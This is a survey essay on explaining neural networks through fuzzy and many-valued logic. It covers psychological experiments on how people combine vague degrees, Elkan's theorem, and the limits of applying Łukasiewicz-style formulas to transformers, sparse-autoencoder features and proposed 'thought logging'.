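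They describe temperature as giving "secondary support". But at this humidity, a temperature of 0 would give a score of 0.7, so the actual temperature lowers the score. The 0.09 is the average of a gain of 0.3 when humidity is 0 and a loss of 0.12 when humidity is 0.7. Dhahbi and Schmitt criticize the same kind of cancellation in SHAP.

The numbers also depend on how the attributes are named. If we record dryness (0.3) instead of humidity (0.7), the cheese and its score stay the same, but the starting value becomes 1, because a cheese that is neither dry nor warm is good. Temperature then gets −0.21 instead of 0.09, so a reader needs to know the starting point to make sense of the numbers. The exact calculation also takes time exponential in the number of attributes. Dhahbi and Schmitt did not test whether non-experts understand the results better than they understand the trees.

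### Networks as scattering matrices

*Addressing the interpretability problem for deep learning using many valued quantum logic* (Shah, 2020) uses much more of quantum theory. It starts from convolutional deep belief networks, which learn the probability distribution of inputs such as images and can generate new examples. Shah replaces the network with an idealized version that has infinitely many layers, each differing infinitesimally from the next. Physicists use the same mathematics to describe how a system looks at gradually changing scales.

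The logic comes from the scattering matrix of quantum field theory. For each possible set of incoming particles and each possible set of outgoing ones, this matrix gives the amplitude for the first to turn into the second. The squared size of the amplitude yields a probability. Quantum computers use gates that transform two-valued units in a similar, reversible way, and other gates act on units with more values. Shah treats the number of particles with a given momentum (0, 1, 2 and so on) as the value of such a unit. The scattering matrix is then a quantum gate with infinitely many values, which are particle counts rather than degrees of truth.

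The argument connects the network to this matrix in three steps:

1. The probability distribution of the inputs determines a function that summarizes the idealized network.
2. That function determines the correlations between the values at different points of the input.
3. A standard formula from physics turns the correlations into the entries of the scattering matrix.

Each step is also reversible, so the matrix contains the same information as the distribution of the inputs. Shah calculates the correlations by adding layers on top of the network and averaging their outputs over many generated samples.

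Shah concludes that this gives deep networks the interpretability of a logic "without compromising their computing efficiency". The paper contains no experiment, running time or trained network to support this. The averages are exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, the idealized network has infinitely many layers, and the matrix has infinitely many entries. A practical version would have to use a finite number of each, and Shah does not estimate how much computation that would take or how much error it would introduce.

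It is equally doubtful that quantum-inspired logic makes networks easier to interpret. Shah does not extract a formula from any network, and a matrix entry about particles with certain momenta has no obvious meaning for a photograph. The matrix also describes which inputs are likely, which doesn't explain why a classifier chose one answer over another.

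## Do people understand explanations stated in degrees of truth?

People can judge how well a word such as "tall" applies, but they don't combine these judgments the way Łukasiewicz logic does. In some experiments the minimum comes closest to how they use "and", and in others no t-norm fits. A reader can therefore understand every word in an extracted formula and still misjudge its score.

### Combining two properties

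Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004, *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information*) asked 60 students to rate colored shapes ranging from a circle through flatter ellipses to a line. The students used a sliding scale from 0% to 100% to rate how well each shape matched a circle, each color matched green, and each combination matched a green circle. Another 25 students did the same with red.

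The table gives some of the average ratings for green as degrees, followed by what each t-norm predicts for "green circle". (The predictions use the unrounded ratings.)

| Picture | Circle | Green | Green circle | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ellipse | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Circle in a half-green color | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
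| Ellipse in the same half-green color | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 |

For the first two pictures, the students rated the combination higher than its weaker half. No t-norm can produce such a rating, because its result never exceeds the smaller of the two degrees. The good half of the picture seems to make up for the mediocre half. For the third picture, where both halves are mediocre, the minimum is nearly right and the Łukasiewicz "and" gives far too low a degree.

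Hans-Jürgen Zimmermann and Peter Zysno had reported this kind of compensation in 1980. They modeled it with a mixture of the product "and" and the matching "or":

(ab)^γ × (a + b − ab)^(1−γ).

If γ is 1, this is the plain product, and smaller values allow more compensation. Gediga and colleagues refitted their data on tiles and got a γ of about 0.41. For an applicant whose income is high to degree 0.7 and whose record is long to degree 0.6, that γ gives 0.65, which is between the two degrees and higher than the result from any of the three t-norms.

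But other formulas also fit. On the tile data, a weighted average of the minimum and the maximum explained slightly more of the variation (94.2% against 92.5%). On a second set of data from 1980, which used verbal descriptions, the product raised to a power of about 0.6 fit best of the four formulas. The product raised to a power of about 2/3 explained 97% of the variation in the average ratings of green circles.

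However, a rule that each person follows may not fit their average ratings. Suppose two people both rate a combination by adding two thirds of the lower degree to one third of the higher. If one rates the parts 0.9 and 0.1 and the other rates them 0.1 and 0.9, both give the combination 0.37. Their average ratings for the parts are 0.5 and 0.5, for which the same rule predicts 0.5. When Gediga and colleagues fitted each student separately, the weighted average of minimum and maximum did best, with about 80% of the weight on the minimum, but it explained only about half of the variation.

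Earlier studies also disagree. According to Gediga and colleagues, one gave some support to the product, another favored the minimum, and two found strong support for averaging and almost none for any t-norm. In a study of colors, people could rate an orange patch higher as orange than as either red or yellow, although orange is supposedly "red and yellow".

Fuzzy logicians can reply that many of these experiments measure resemblance to a typical example, not truth. An ostrich is a poor example of a bird, but "an ostrich is a bird" is completely true. This is a good reason not to reject a t-norm as a theory of truth because of the green circles alone. The reply helps less when the goal is to explain a network, because readers may combine the degrees in a formula the way people did in the experiments. For an applicant with no debt and with income and record both at 0.5, the loan formula gives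 0, but a reader who combined degrees as the students did on average would expect about 0.4.

### "Tall and not tall"

Borderline cases also test how people understand "not". Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), showed 76 undergraduates a picture of five suspects in a police line-up, from 5′4″ to 6′6″ tall. For each suspect, the students marked four statements "true", "false" or "can't tell". The answers for the 5′11″ suspect were as follows.

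| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

At the middle height, and only there, more students accepted "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Both Schmitt's quantum-inspired logic and the Łukasiewicz "and" make this statement completely false at every height. The product gives it a degree of truth of at most 0.25. The minimum fits the pattern best, because it gives the statement a degree of up to 0.5, with the peak in the middle.

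The minimum cannot explain the individual answers, though. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 11 had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false. If people call a statement true whenever its degree is high enough, no t-norm can produce those 11 students' answers, since a conjunction can't be truer than either of its parts.

Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that the meaning of "tall" changes with the sentence. Suppose the reasonable cutoffs for "tall" are 177, 180 and 182 cm, and somebody is 179 cm. People read a simple statement strictly, as true only if it holds by every reasonable cutoff, so they reject both "tall" and "not tall". Under the strict reading, "tall and not tall" could never be true, so people read it as "tall by some cutoffs and not by others", which is true of this person. On this account, people don't calculate a sentence's degree of truth from fixed degrees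 for its parts.

These percentages count people who chose between fixed answers, so they are not truth degrees. Asking for degrees directly also has a problem. Alxatib and Pelletier point out that people offered an intermediate answer may reserve "completely true" for giants. Still, other experiments have found similar results. Ripley (2011) showed people a circle and a square, and they agreed most with "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" at middling distances.

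### Can one function fit every "and"?

In 1975, the philosophers Kit Fine and Hans Kamp argued against calculating the degree of a sentence from the degrees of its parts. Suppose that an applicant's income is high to degree 0.5, so that "the income is not high" also has degree 0.5. Now compare two statements:

- the income is high and the income is high
- the income is high and the income is not high

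Suppose a statement A and its negation are both true to degree 0.5. "A and A" should also have degree 0.5 because it only repeats A, while "A and not A" should have degree 0 because it is a contradiction. But both statements combine 0.5 with 0.5. A t-norm, the function that computes "and", always gives the same result for the same inputs, so none of the three main t-norms gets both statements right.

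One reply is that the second statement isn't completely false. Critics who say it must be are assuming a law of classical logic that fuzzy logicians reject for vague words. The line-up experiment suggests that many ordinary speakers reject it too.

Another reply is to use both kinds of "and". Łukasiewicz logic can define the minimum, so it can use that for the first statement and ⊙ for the second. This gives the desired degrees, but somebody has to choose the right "and" for each sentence based on its content.

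Some philosophers also argue that knowing what "tall" means doesn't commit a speaker to any particular answer about such odd sentences. If so, people's answers are weak evidence of what the word means. This argument can defend fuzzy logic as a theory of meaning, but it doesn't help fuzzy explanations, because their success depends on how readers interpret the words.

Sauerland (2011), in *Vagueness in Language*, tested the first reply using ordinary speakers' own ratings. Participants rated two borderline statements, A and B, their negations, and combinations of these on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings of the parts were close: 45 for A, 42 for B, 46 for "not A" and 47 for "not B". Any fixed continuous function of these ratings should therefore give similar results for all four combinations.

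| Statement | Average rating | Predicted by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A and not A | 43 | 45 |
| B and not B | 47 | 42 |
| A and not B | 43 | 45 |
| B and not A | 26 | 42 |

The Łukasiewicz "and" predicts 0 for every row, and the product predicts about 20. Sauerland took the low rating in the last row as evidence against fuzzy logic in general. Bob van Tiel, in Snippets' *Special issue in honor of Uli Sauerland* (2019), objected that this rating is surprising on any theory, since "A and not B" was rated as expected. He added that the minimum predicted the ratings of the contradictions almost perfectly.

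Van Tiel showed 288 people circles of varying size and redness and asked whether a sentence was true of each. The truth degree of a simple sentence such as "the circle is big" was its share of "true" answers. For sentences like "the circle is red and not big", the minimum of the two parts' truth degrees predicted people's answers well, with a correlation of 0.81. For contradictions like "the circle is big and not big", the correlation was only 0.24. The minimum may therefore work for an "and" between different properties but fail when the same property appears twice, which matters because extracted formulas often repeat a variable.

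Kalvelyte reports an experiment on longer combinations in which people first judged how well "tall" applied to each student in a group and then judged "All of the students are tall". The results favored Gödel logic, which uses the minimum, over product and Łukasiewicz logic. The three logics' predictions can differ widely if one reads the sentence as a chain of "and"s. For ten students who are each tall to degree 0.9, the minimum gives 0.9, the product gives 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0.

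### Elkan's theorem

The best-known attack on fuzzy logic from within computer science is by Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. Elkan used the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − x for "not", and also required logically equivalent statements to have the same degree. In Boolean logic, "if A then B" can take either of these forms:

- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

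But if A has degree 0.2 and B has degree 0.4, the first form has degree 0.8 and the second has degree 0.6. Elkan proved that if the two forms must agree for every pair of statements, B must have either the same degree as A or 1 minus that degree. The whole system can then have at most two truth degrees.

Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets replied in the same issue that no serious fuzzy logician had ever required all Boolean equivalences to hold. The second form depends on "B or not B" being completely true, which is not the case for vague statements in fuzzy logic. The theorem therefore shows that a logic with more than two degrees can't obey all the Boolean laws under these connectives, which users of fuzzy logic already knew. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) later gave simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*.

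Elkan answered that people might use the equivalence without noticing, for example when compiling a set of rules. This is a good warning to readers of formulas. Łukasiewicz logic doesn't satisfy the equivalence either. For the degrees 0.2 and 0.4, the first form has degree 1 and the second has degree 0.8. Someone who rewrites an extracted formula using Boolean rules may therefore change the scores.

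Other arguments in the debate concerned the difference between truth and uncertainty. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined a man whose plane has crashed, with no news of survivors. If "he is alive" has degree 0.5, then "he is dead" also has degree 0.5, and taking the minimum for "and" makes "he is both dead and alive" half true. That is absurd, but the example uses 0.5 to express ignorance about a statement that is either true or false. Dubois and colleagues insisted on distinguishing such cases from vague ones like "he is tall".

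Elkan's example was a melon, with evidence of strength 0.5 that it is red inside and 0.8 that it is green outside. Elkan argued that the two signs support each other, so the evidence that it is a watermelon should be stronger than 0.5, but taking the minimum of the two strengths gives 0.5. Dubois and colleagues pointed out that probability theory wouldn't give more than 0.5 either, because Elkan had defined a watermelon as a melon that is both red inside and green outside. If the green rind makes a red inside more likely, the 0.5 should already reflect that.

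Elkan doubted that the distinction between degrees of truth and probabilities is always clear. The degree to which "1.80 m is tall" is true might just be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. Van Tiel's experiment measured degrees of truth in much this way.

B. Chandrasekaran, another participant, asked whether fuzzy set theory was meant to describe human reasoning. In work on medical diagnosis, Chandrasekaran's group had found that experts combined evidence differently depending on the disease and the purpose. A rule that works for combining two signs of liver disease might be wrong for two signs of heart disease. If this is typical, no single t-norm will match expert judgment across subjects.

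The "paradox" in Elkan's title was that fuzzy logic worked well in practice while its foundations remained under attack. Elkan attributed this success to the design of fuzzy controllers, which typically had fewer than 100 rules, didn't chain rules together, and had numbers that engineers or learning algorithms could adjust. On that view, a successful controller isn't evidence that its logic matches human thinking. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's contrast between controllers and expert systems but agrees that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to give positive reasons for using it to model vagueness.

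### Reading a Łukasiewicz formula

Łukasiewicz formulas are especially hard to read because repeating a condition changes its degree of truth. Repetition adds nothing in ordinary English, so a careful reader would cross out the copies, which would remove the whole peak in the hat formula.

Readers can go wrong even if they leave the formula intact. The relaxed loan neuron, σ(x1 − x2 + x3), has the formula

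((x3 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ x1) ⊙ (x3 ⊕ ¬x2).

For an applicant with income 0.4, debt 0.1 and record 0.4, the score is 0.7, so the bank approves the loan. A reader who takes "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum gets 0.4 and wrongly expects a rejection, even though the formula has perfect fidelity to the network.

More natural wording can help with simple cases. We can reasonably paraphrase x ⊙ x as "very high income" and x ⊕ x as "at least moderately high income". The hat formula then becomes "at least moderately high but not very high", which correctly suggests a peak in the middle. But English has few such phrases, and many extracted formulas repeat variables dozens or thousands of times.

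Exact degrees of truth are also hard to put into words. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe asks what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 instead of 0.321. Logicians can answer that their job is to calculate with degrees, not to supply them. According to *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, constants for particular truth degrees have so far been used only as a technical means of calibration. In the paper's translation, they encode a network's weights and biases, so a reader can't work out their meaning from the ordinary use of "true".

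Naming each repeated part of a formula shortens it but may not make it easier to use. In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues tested how well people could work with sets of Boolean rules. Participants predicted an answer from the rules, checked a suggested answer, or said whether a change in the inputs would alter the answer. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did. The substitution graph replaces repetition with new names, so it may replace a smaller difficulty with a larger one. However, the result may not carry over to Łukasiewicz formulas, because repeating a condition can change their degree of truth, whereas it doesn't change the truth value of a Boolean rule.

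Tasks like these measure understanding better than asking people which explanation they prefer. Someone may like the English version of the loan formula because it is short and familiar, yet misjudge how strict it is. A fair test of a Łukasiewicz explanation would ask people to use the formula to predict new applicants' scores, and separately record how clear they found the formula.

Such a test should also include a version without the word "and". For an applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and record 0.6, it could read "You lost 0.4 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0.4 for record, and the score cannot go below 0". This describes the same calculation without suggesting that the reader should take the minimum.

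## Can these methods be applied to large language models?

So far, these methods can be applied only on a small scale or to parts of a model. A single layer of a language model can have thousands of times as many weights as the largest networks that Preto and Finger translated exactly into logic. The softmax, a basic operation in language models, also has no exact formula in any of the logics. But fuzzy logic can be built into small language models, and rules about a few nameable features may be a realistic goal for large ones.

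### Size

| Network | Size |
|---|---|
| Largest networks translated into formulas by Preto and Finger | about 25,000 connections |
| Emotion network read as weighted defaults, tested only on recorded images | 2.9 million connections |
| Fuzzy surrogate for the final layers of an image classifier | 10 classes, up to 60,000 stored patterns |
| Digit classifier made of logic gates | 384,000 gates |
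| Language model with some fuzzy-logic units | 125 million parameters |
| One feedforward layer of Llama-3.1-8B | 176 million weights |

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, is small by current standards, but each of its 32 feedforward layers has 14,336 hidden units. Preto and Finger's translation includes every weight, and reading the weights of just one of these layers at one per second would take more than five years.

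Surrogates don't have to include the model's weights, but a surrogate for a language model has to imitate choices among many more options. The image classifier chose among ten classes, while even GPT-2, a small language model, chooses the next piece of text from 50,257 possibilities. Building a surrogate for one narrow question, such as whether a model will refuse a request, would be easier.

### The parts of a transformer

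Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from other tokens and then processes each token separately in a feedforward network. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) write out these steps as equations in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, so the steps can be compared with the logics one by one.

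The feedforward network in "Attention Is All You Need" uses the ReLU, so the exact results for ReLU networks apply to it. Many language models use other activation functions. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve that no formula of these logics can represent exactly. In each hidden unit, the Llama models pass one signal through another smooth curve and multiply the result by a second signal.

Attention begins with a score for each pair of tokens. The model computes a list of numbers called a "query" for one token and a list called a "key" for the other. It multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each list. Both lists depend on the input, so the score involves multiplying signals by each other. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* doesn't discuss attention, but its result for ReLU-polynomials, which uses Rational Pavelka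 logic with the product t-norm, covers such scores. In GPT-2 each list has 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. With 128 entries the divisor is irrational, so the logic needs real constants instead of rational ones.

The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It applies the exponential function to each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The model uses these weights to average the tokens' third lists, called "values".

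Softmax can't be expressed exactly in ŁΠ½ because it uses the exponential function. Formulas that add, multiply, divide and clip produce functions whose pieces are ratios of polynomials, and no stretch of the exponential curve is such a ratio. The unrestricted version of ŁΠ½ can handle softmax's division, since it can divide one truth degree by a larger one and no softmax weight exceeds 1.

Side conditions don't help with the exponential function either. In a logic with products, requiring Z × Z ↔ x gives the square root of x, which is useful for layer normalization, a step that divides a token's numbers by a measure of their spread. (Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this step out, but warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can express.) But the exponential function satisfies no polynomial equation, so no finite set of such conditions can define it, and a formula can only approximate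 it.

Theorists often replace the softmax with "hard" attention, which uses only the token or tokens with the highest score. ŁΠ½ can express this exactly. Its division-based "if p then q" has degree 1 if p is at most q, and q/p otherwise, so "if p then 0" has degree 1 when p is 0 and degree 0 for every other p. With p = max(0, s2 − s1), this formula has degree 1 if the first score is at least as high as the second, and 0 otherwise. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes one form of hard attention as a good approximation of softmax transformers, but a formula for hard attention would still not be exactly equivalent to the real model.

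Softmax attention can also act as a smooth version of the maximum, one of the fuzzy "or"s. *ANDRE* (2026), which describes a system for learning logical rules, uses it this way. If the truth degrees 0.6 and 0.9 are multiplied by 10 and used as scores, the weighted average of the two degrees is 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. In a language model, the scores and the values come from different learned weights, so there is no general reason to read attention as an "or".

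### Two-valued logics for whole transformers

A formula with a fixed list of variables can describe a transformer only for texts of one length, so logicians who study transformers use quantifiers that range over the positions in a text. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that first-order logic with majority quantifiers ("for most positions, …") can express everything that transformers with a certain limited precision can compute. Other results use counting quantifiers, or a logic of "earlier" and "later" with counting. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results that compare transformers with circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates.

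These logics are all two-valued. The theorems treat a transformer as a device that accepts or rejects a text, typically by checking whether its final output is at least 1/2. They describe what whole classes of transformers can compute, and don't give a readable account of a particular trained model.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) comes closer to many-valued logic. It extends a two-valued logic with an "attention quantifier" that returns a softmax-weighted average over positions. The logic can express softmax because the quantifier includes it, much as weighted defaults include the activation function as a condition, so the logic doesn't explain softmax in simpler terms.

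### Language models with fuzzy units

A model can also include fuzzy logic from the start. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, gave a quarter of the feedforward capacity of a GPT-2-sized model to units that compute

- "A and B" as A × B
- "A and not B" as A × (1 − B)

where A and B are the outputs of sigmoid neurons. The model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.36 after two passes through the training text, compared with 18.32. On a grammar test it scored 79.0%, compared with 82.3%. One weakness was words such as "any" and "ever", which often depend on a negation, even though the units were designed to express "not".

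It is unclear how much of this logic the model used. After the first layer, B averaged 0.5, and Oskin concludes that the units there mostly ignored it and passed on half of A. But B would also average 0.5 if it were clearly true for half the tokens and clearly false for the rest. In related models, Oskin found that A and B both remained active and independent in about half the units. When the feedforward layers consisted entirely of fuzzy units, training failed.

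Adding fuzzy quantifiers, such as "some recent token was A", produced some of the most readable units. The quantifiers' memory fades by half in about 1.5 tokens. One kind of unit responds to comparatives such as "larger" and helps to predict "than". Such units made up a few percent of the network.

Oskin's second experiment in *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) kept the softmax but turned the values that attention averages into truth degrees. Across five designs, 44% to 62% of the value channels varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. About half of these had a clear meaning, such as economic topics or the ends of clauses. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of an ordinary model, though Oskin trained each version only once.

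Oskin then combined both kinds of fuzzy unit in one model. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicted "worst" with a probability of 0.83. Attention heads and fuzzy units accounted for three quarters of the score for "worst". One unit promoted superlatives and another promoted negative words, which Oskin summarizes as "superlative" and "negation" combining to give "worst". However, the model adds the two contributions, so the "and" is Oskin's interpretation, not an operation in the model. The superlative unit has the form "determiner and not determiner", with two different detectors for words such as "the". This form is readable but doesn't explain why the unit promotes superlatives.

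This whole model has fewer parameters than one feedforward layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Rules about learned features

For an existing model, it is more practical to look for nameable features inside it and state rules about those. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal signals as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the signals. Each position in the list is called a feature, and many features respond to something people can name. Unlike networks trained on labelled concepts, an autoencoder doesn't need anyone to choose the concepts in advance.

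*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. In a rule about one moment in the model's processing, the positive conditions could therefore come from about 100 features, while the negated conditions could use any of the others.

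Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give an example that could become a rule, in which features for Michael Jordan and sport combine to form a feature for discussion about basketball. To state this in fuzzy logic, one has to choose an "and" and turn the activations into truth degrees, for instance by dividing each feature's activation by its highest recorded value. If the first two features have degrees 0.8 and 0.6, the minimum predicts 0.6 for basketball, the product 0.48 and the Łukasiewicz "and" 0.4. The model wasn't built from any of these, so one has to compare the predictions with its actual activations to see which fits. A stricter test would be to switch off the Michael Jordan feature and check whether the basketball feature falls as the rule predicts.

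Such rules can only be as clear as the features they use. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to check whether each feature was tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed, although this share depends on the chosen cutoffs. In 88% to 100% of pairs of comparable features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the passing feature changed the score of its main token more than switching off the failing one did. Features that fail may still do something useful, such as directing attention, but rules that use them are harder to put into words.

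In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) objects that an autoencoder is a second model, which people have to understand before it can explain the first. Oskin instead examines a model's own feedforward units and attention channels. In one small model, eight of these components were enough to produce the predicted token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. Eight randomly chosen components were never enough in 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough.

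This suggests that an explanation of a single prediction could be short. But the other components were removed at only one position, so the few that remained still relied on the full model's processing of the earlier text. These remaining components are also hard to name. In the small model, about three quarters of what drove a feedforward unit didn't correspond to any category of words.

### Truth degrees or credences?

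Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to explain an AI system. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the complete statement is known, the system could believe it, have it as a goal or merely suppose it. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's attitudes to whole statements over time. In a chess example, one entry records a credence of 0.8 in the statement that a certain queen move will win.

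Current methods provide only parts of such a log. Chalmers considers sparse autoencoders better at finding concepts than at finding whole statements. Classifiers trained on a model's internal signals can recover simple statements, such as "Greg lives in Italy", but researchers have to decide in advance what kinds of statement to look for.

The 0.8 in the chess example is a credence (a degree of belief) rather than a truth degree, because the move will either win or not. An internal activation of 0.6 could represent either. One test would be to tell the system the exact temperature. Its credence in "it is above 25 °C" should then move to 0 or 1, while the truth degree of "it is hot" could stay at 0.6.

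The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether a fuzzy interpretation is right, because the same formula can also describe probabilities. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) interprets a sigmoid neuron as combining two probabilities, using the same formula as the "interactive or" in the fuzzy translation of sigmoid networks. In the probabilistic interpretation, the inputs are independent pieces of evidence for the same statement, whereas in the fuzzy one they are the truth degrees of two different conditions in a rule.

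The difference between degrees of truth and credences matters for any rule that contains "and", because no t-norm always gives the right credence that two statements are both true. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives only the lowest credence that probability theory allows. Rules about statements like "p is probable", as Hájek and colleagues use them, would keep degrees of truth and credences separate.

Goals are harder to fit into such a logic. Chalmers points out that degrees of desire, unlike credences, have no obvious absolute scale. A log could record that a system prefers winning to drawing, but "the system wants to win, to degree 0.8" would have no clear meaning until someone defined what 0 and 1 stand for.
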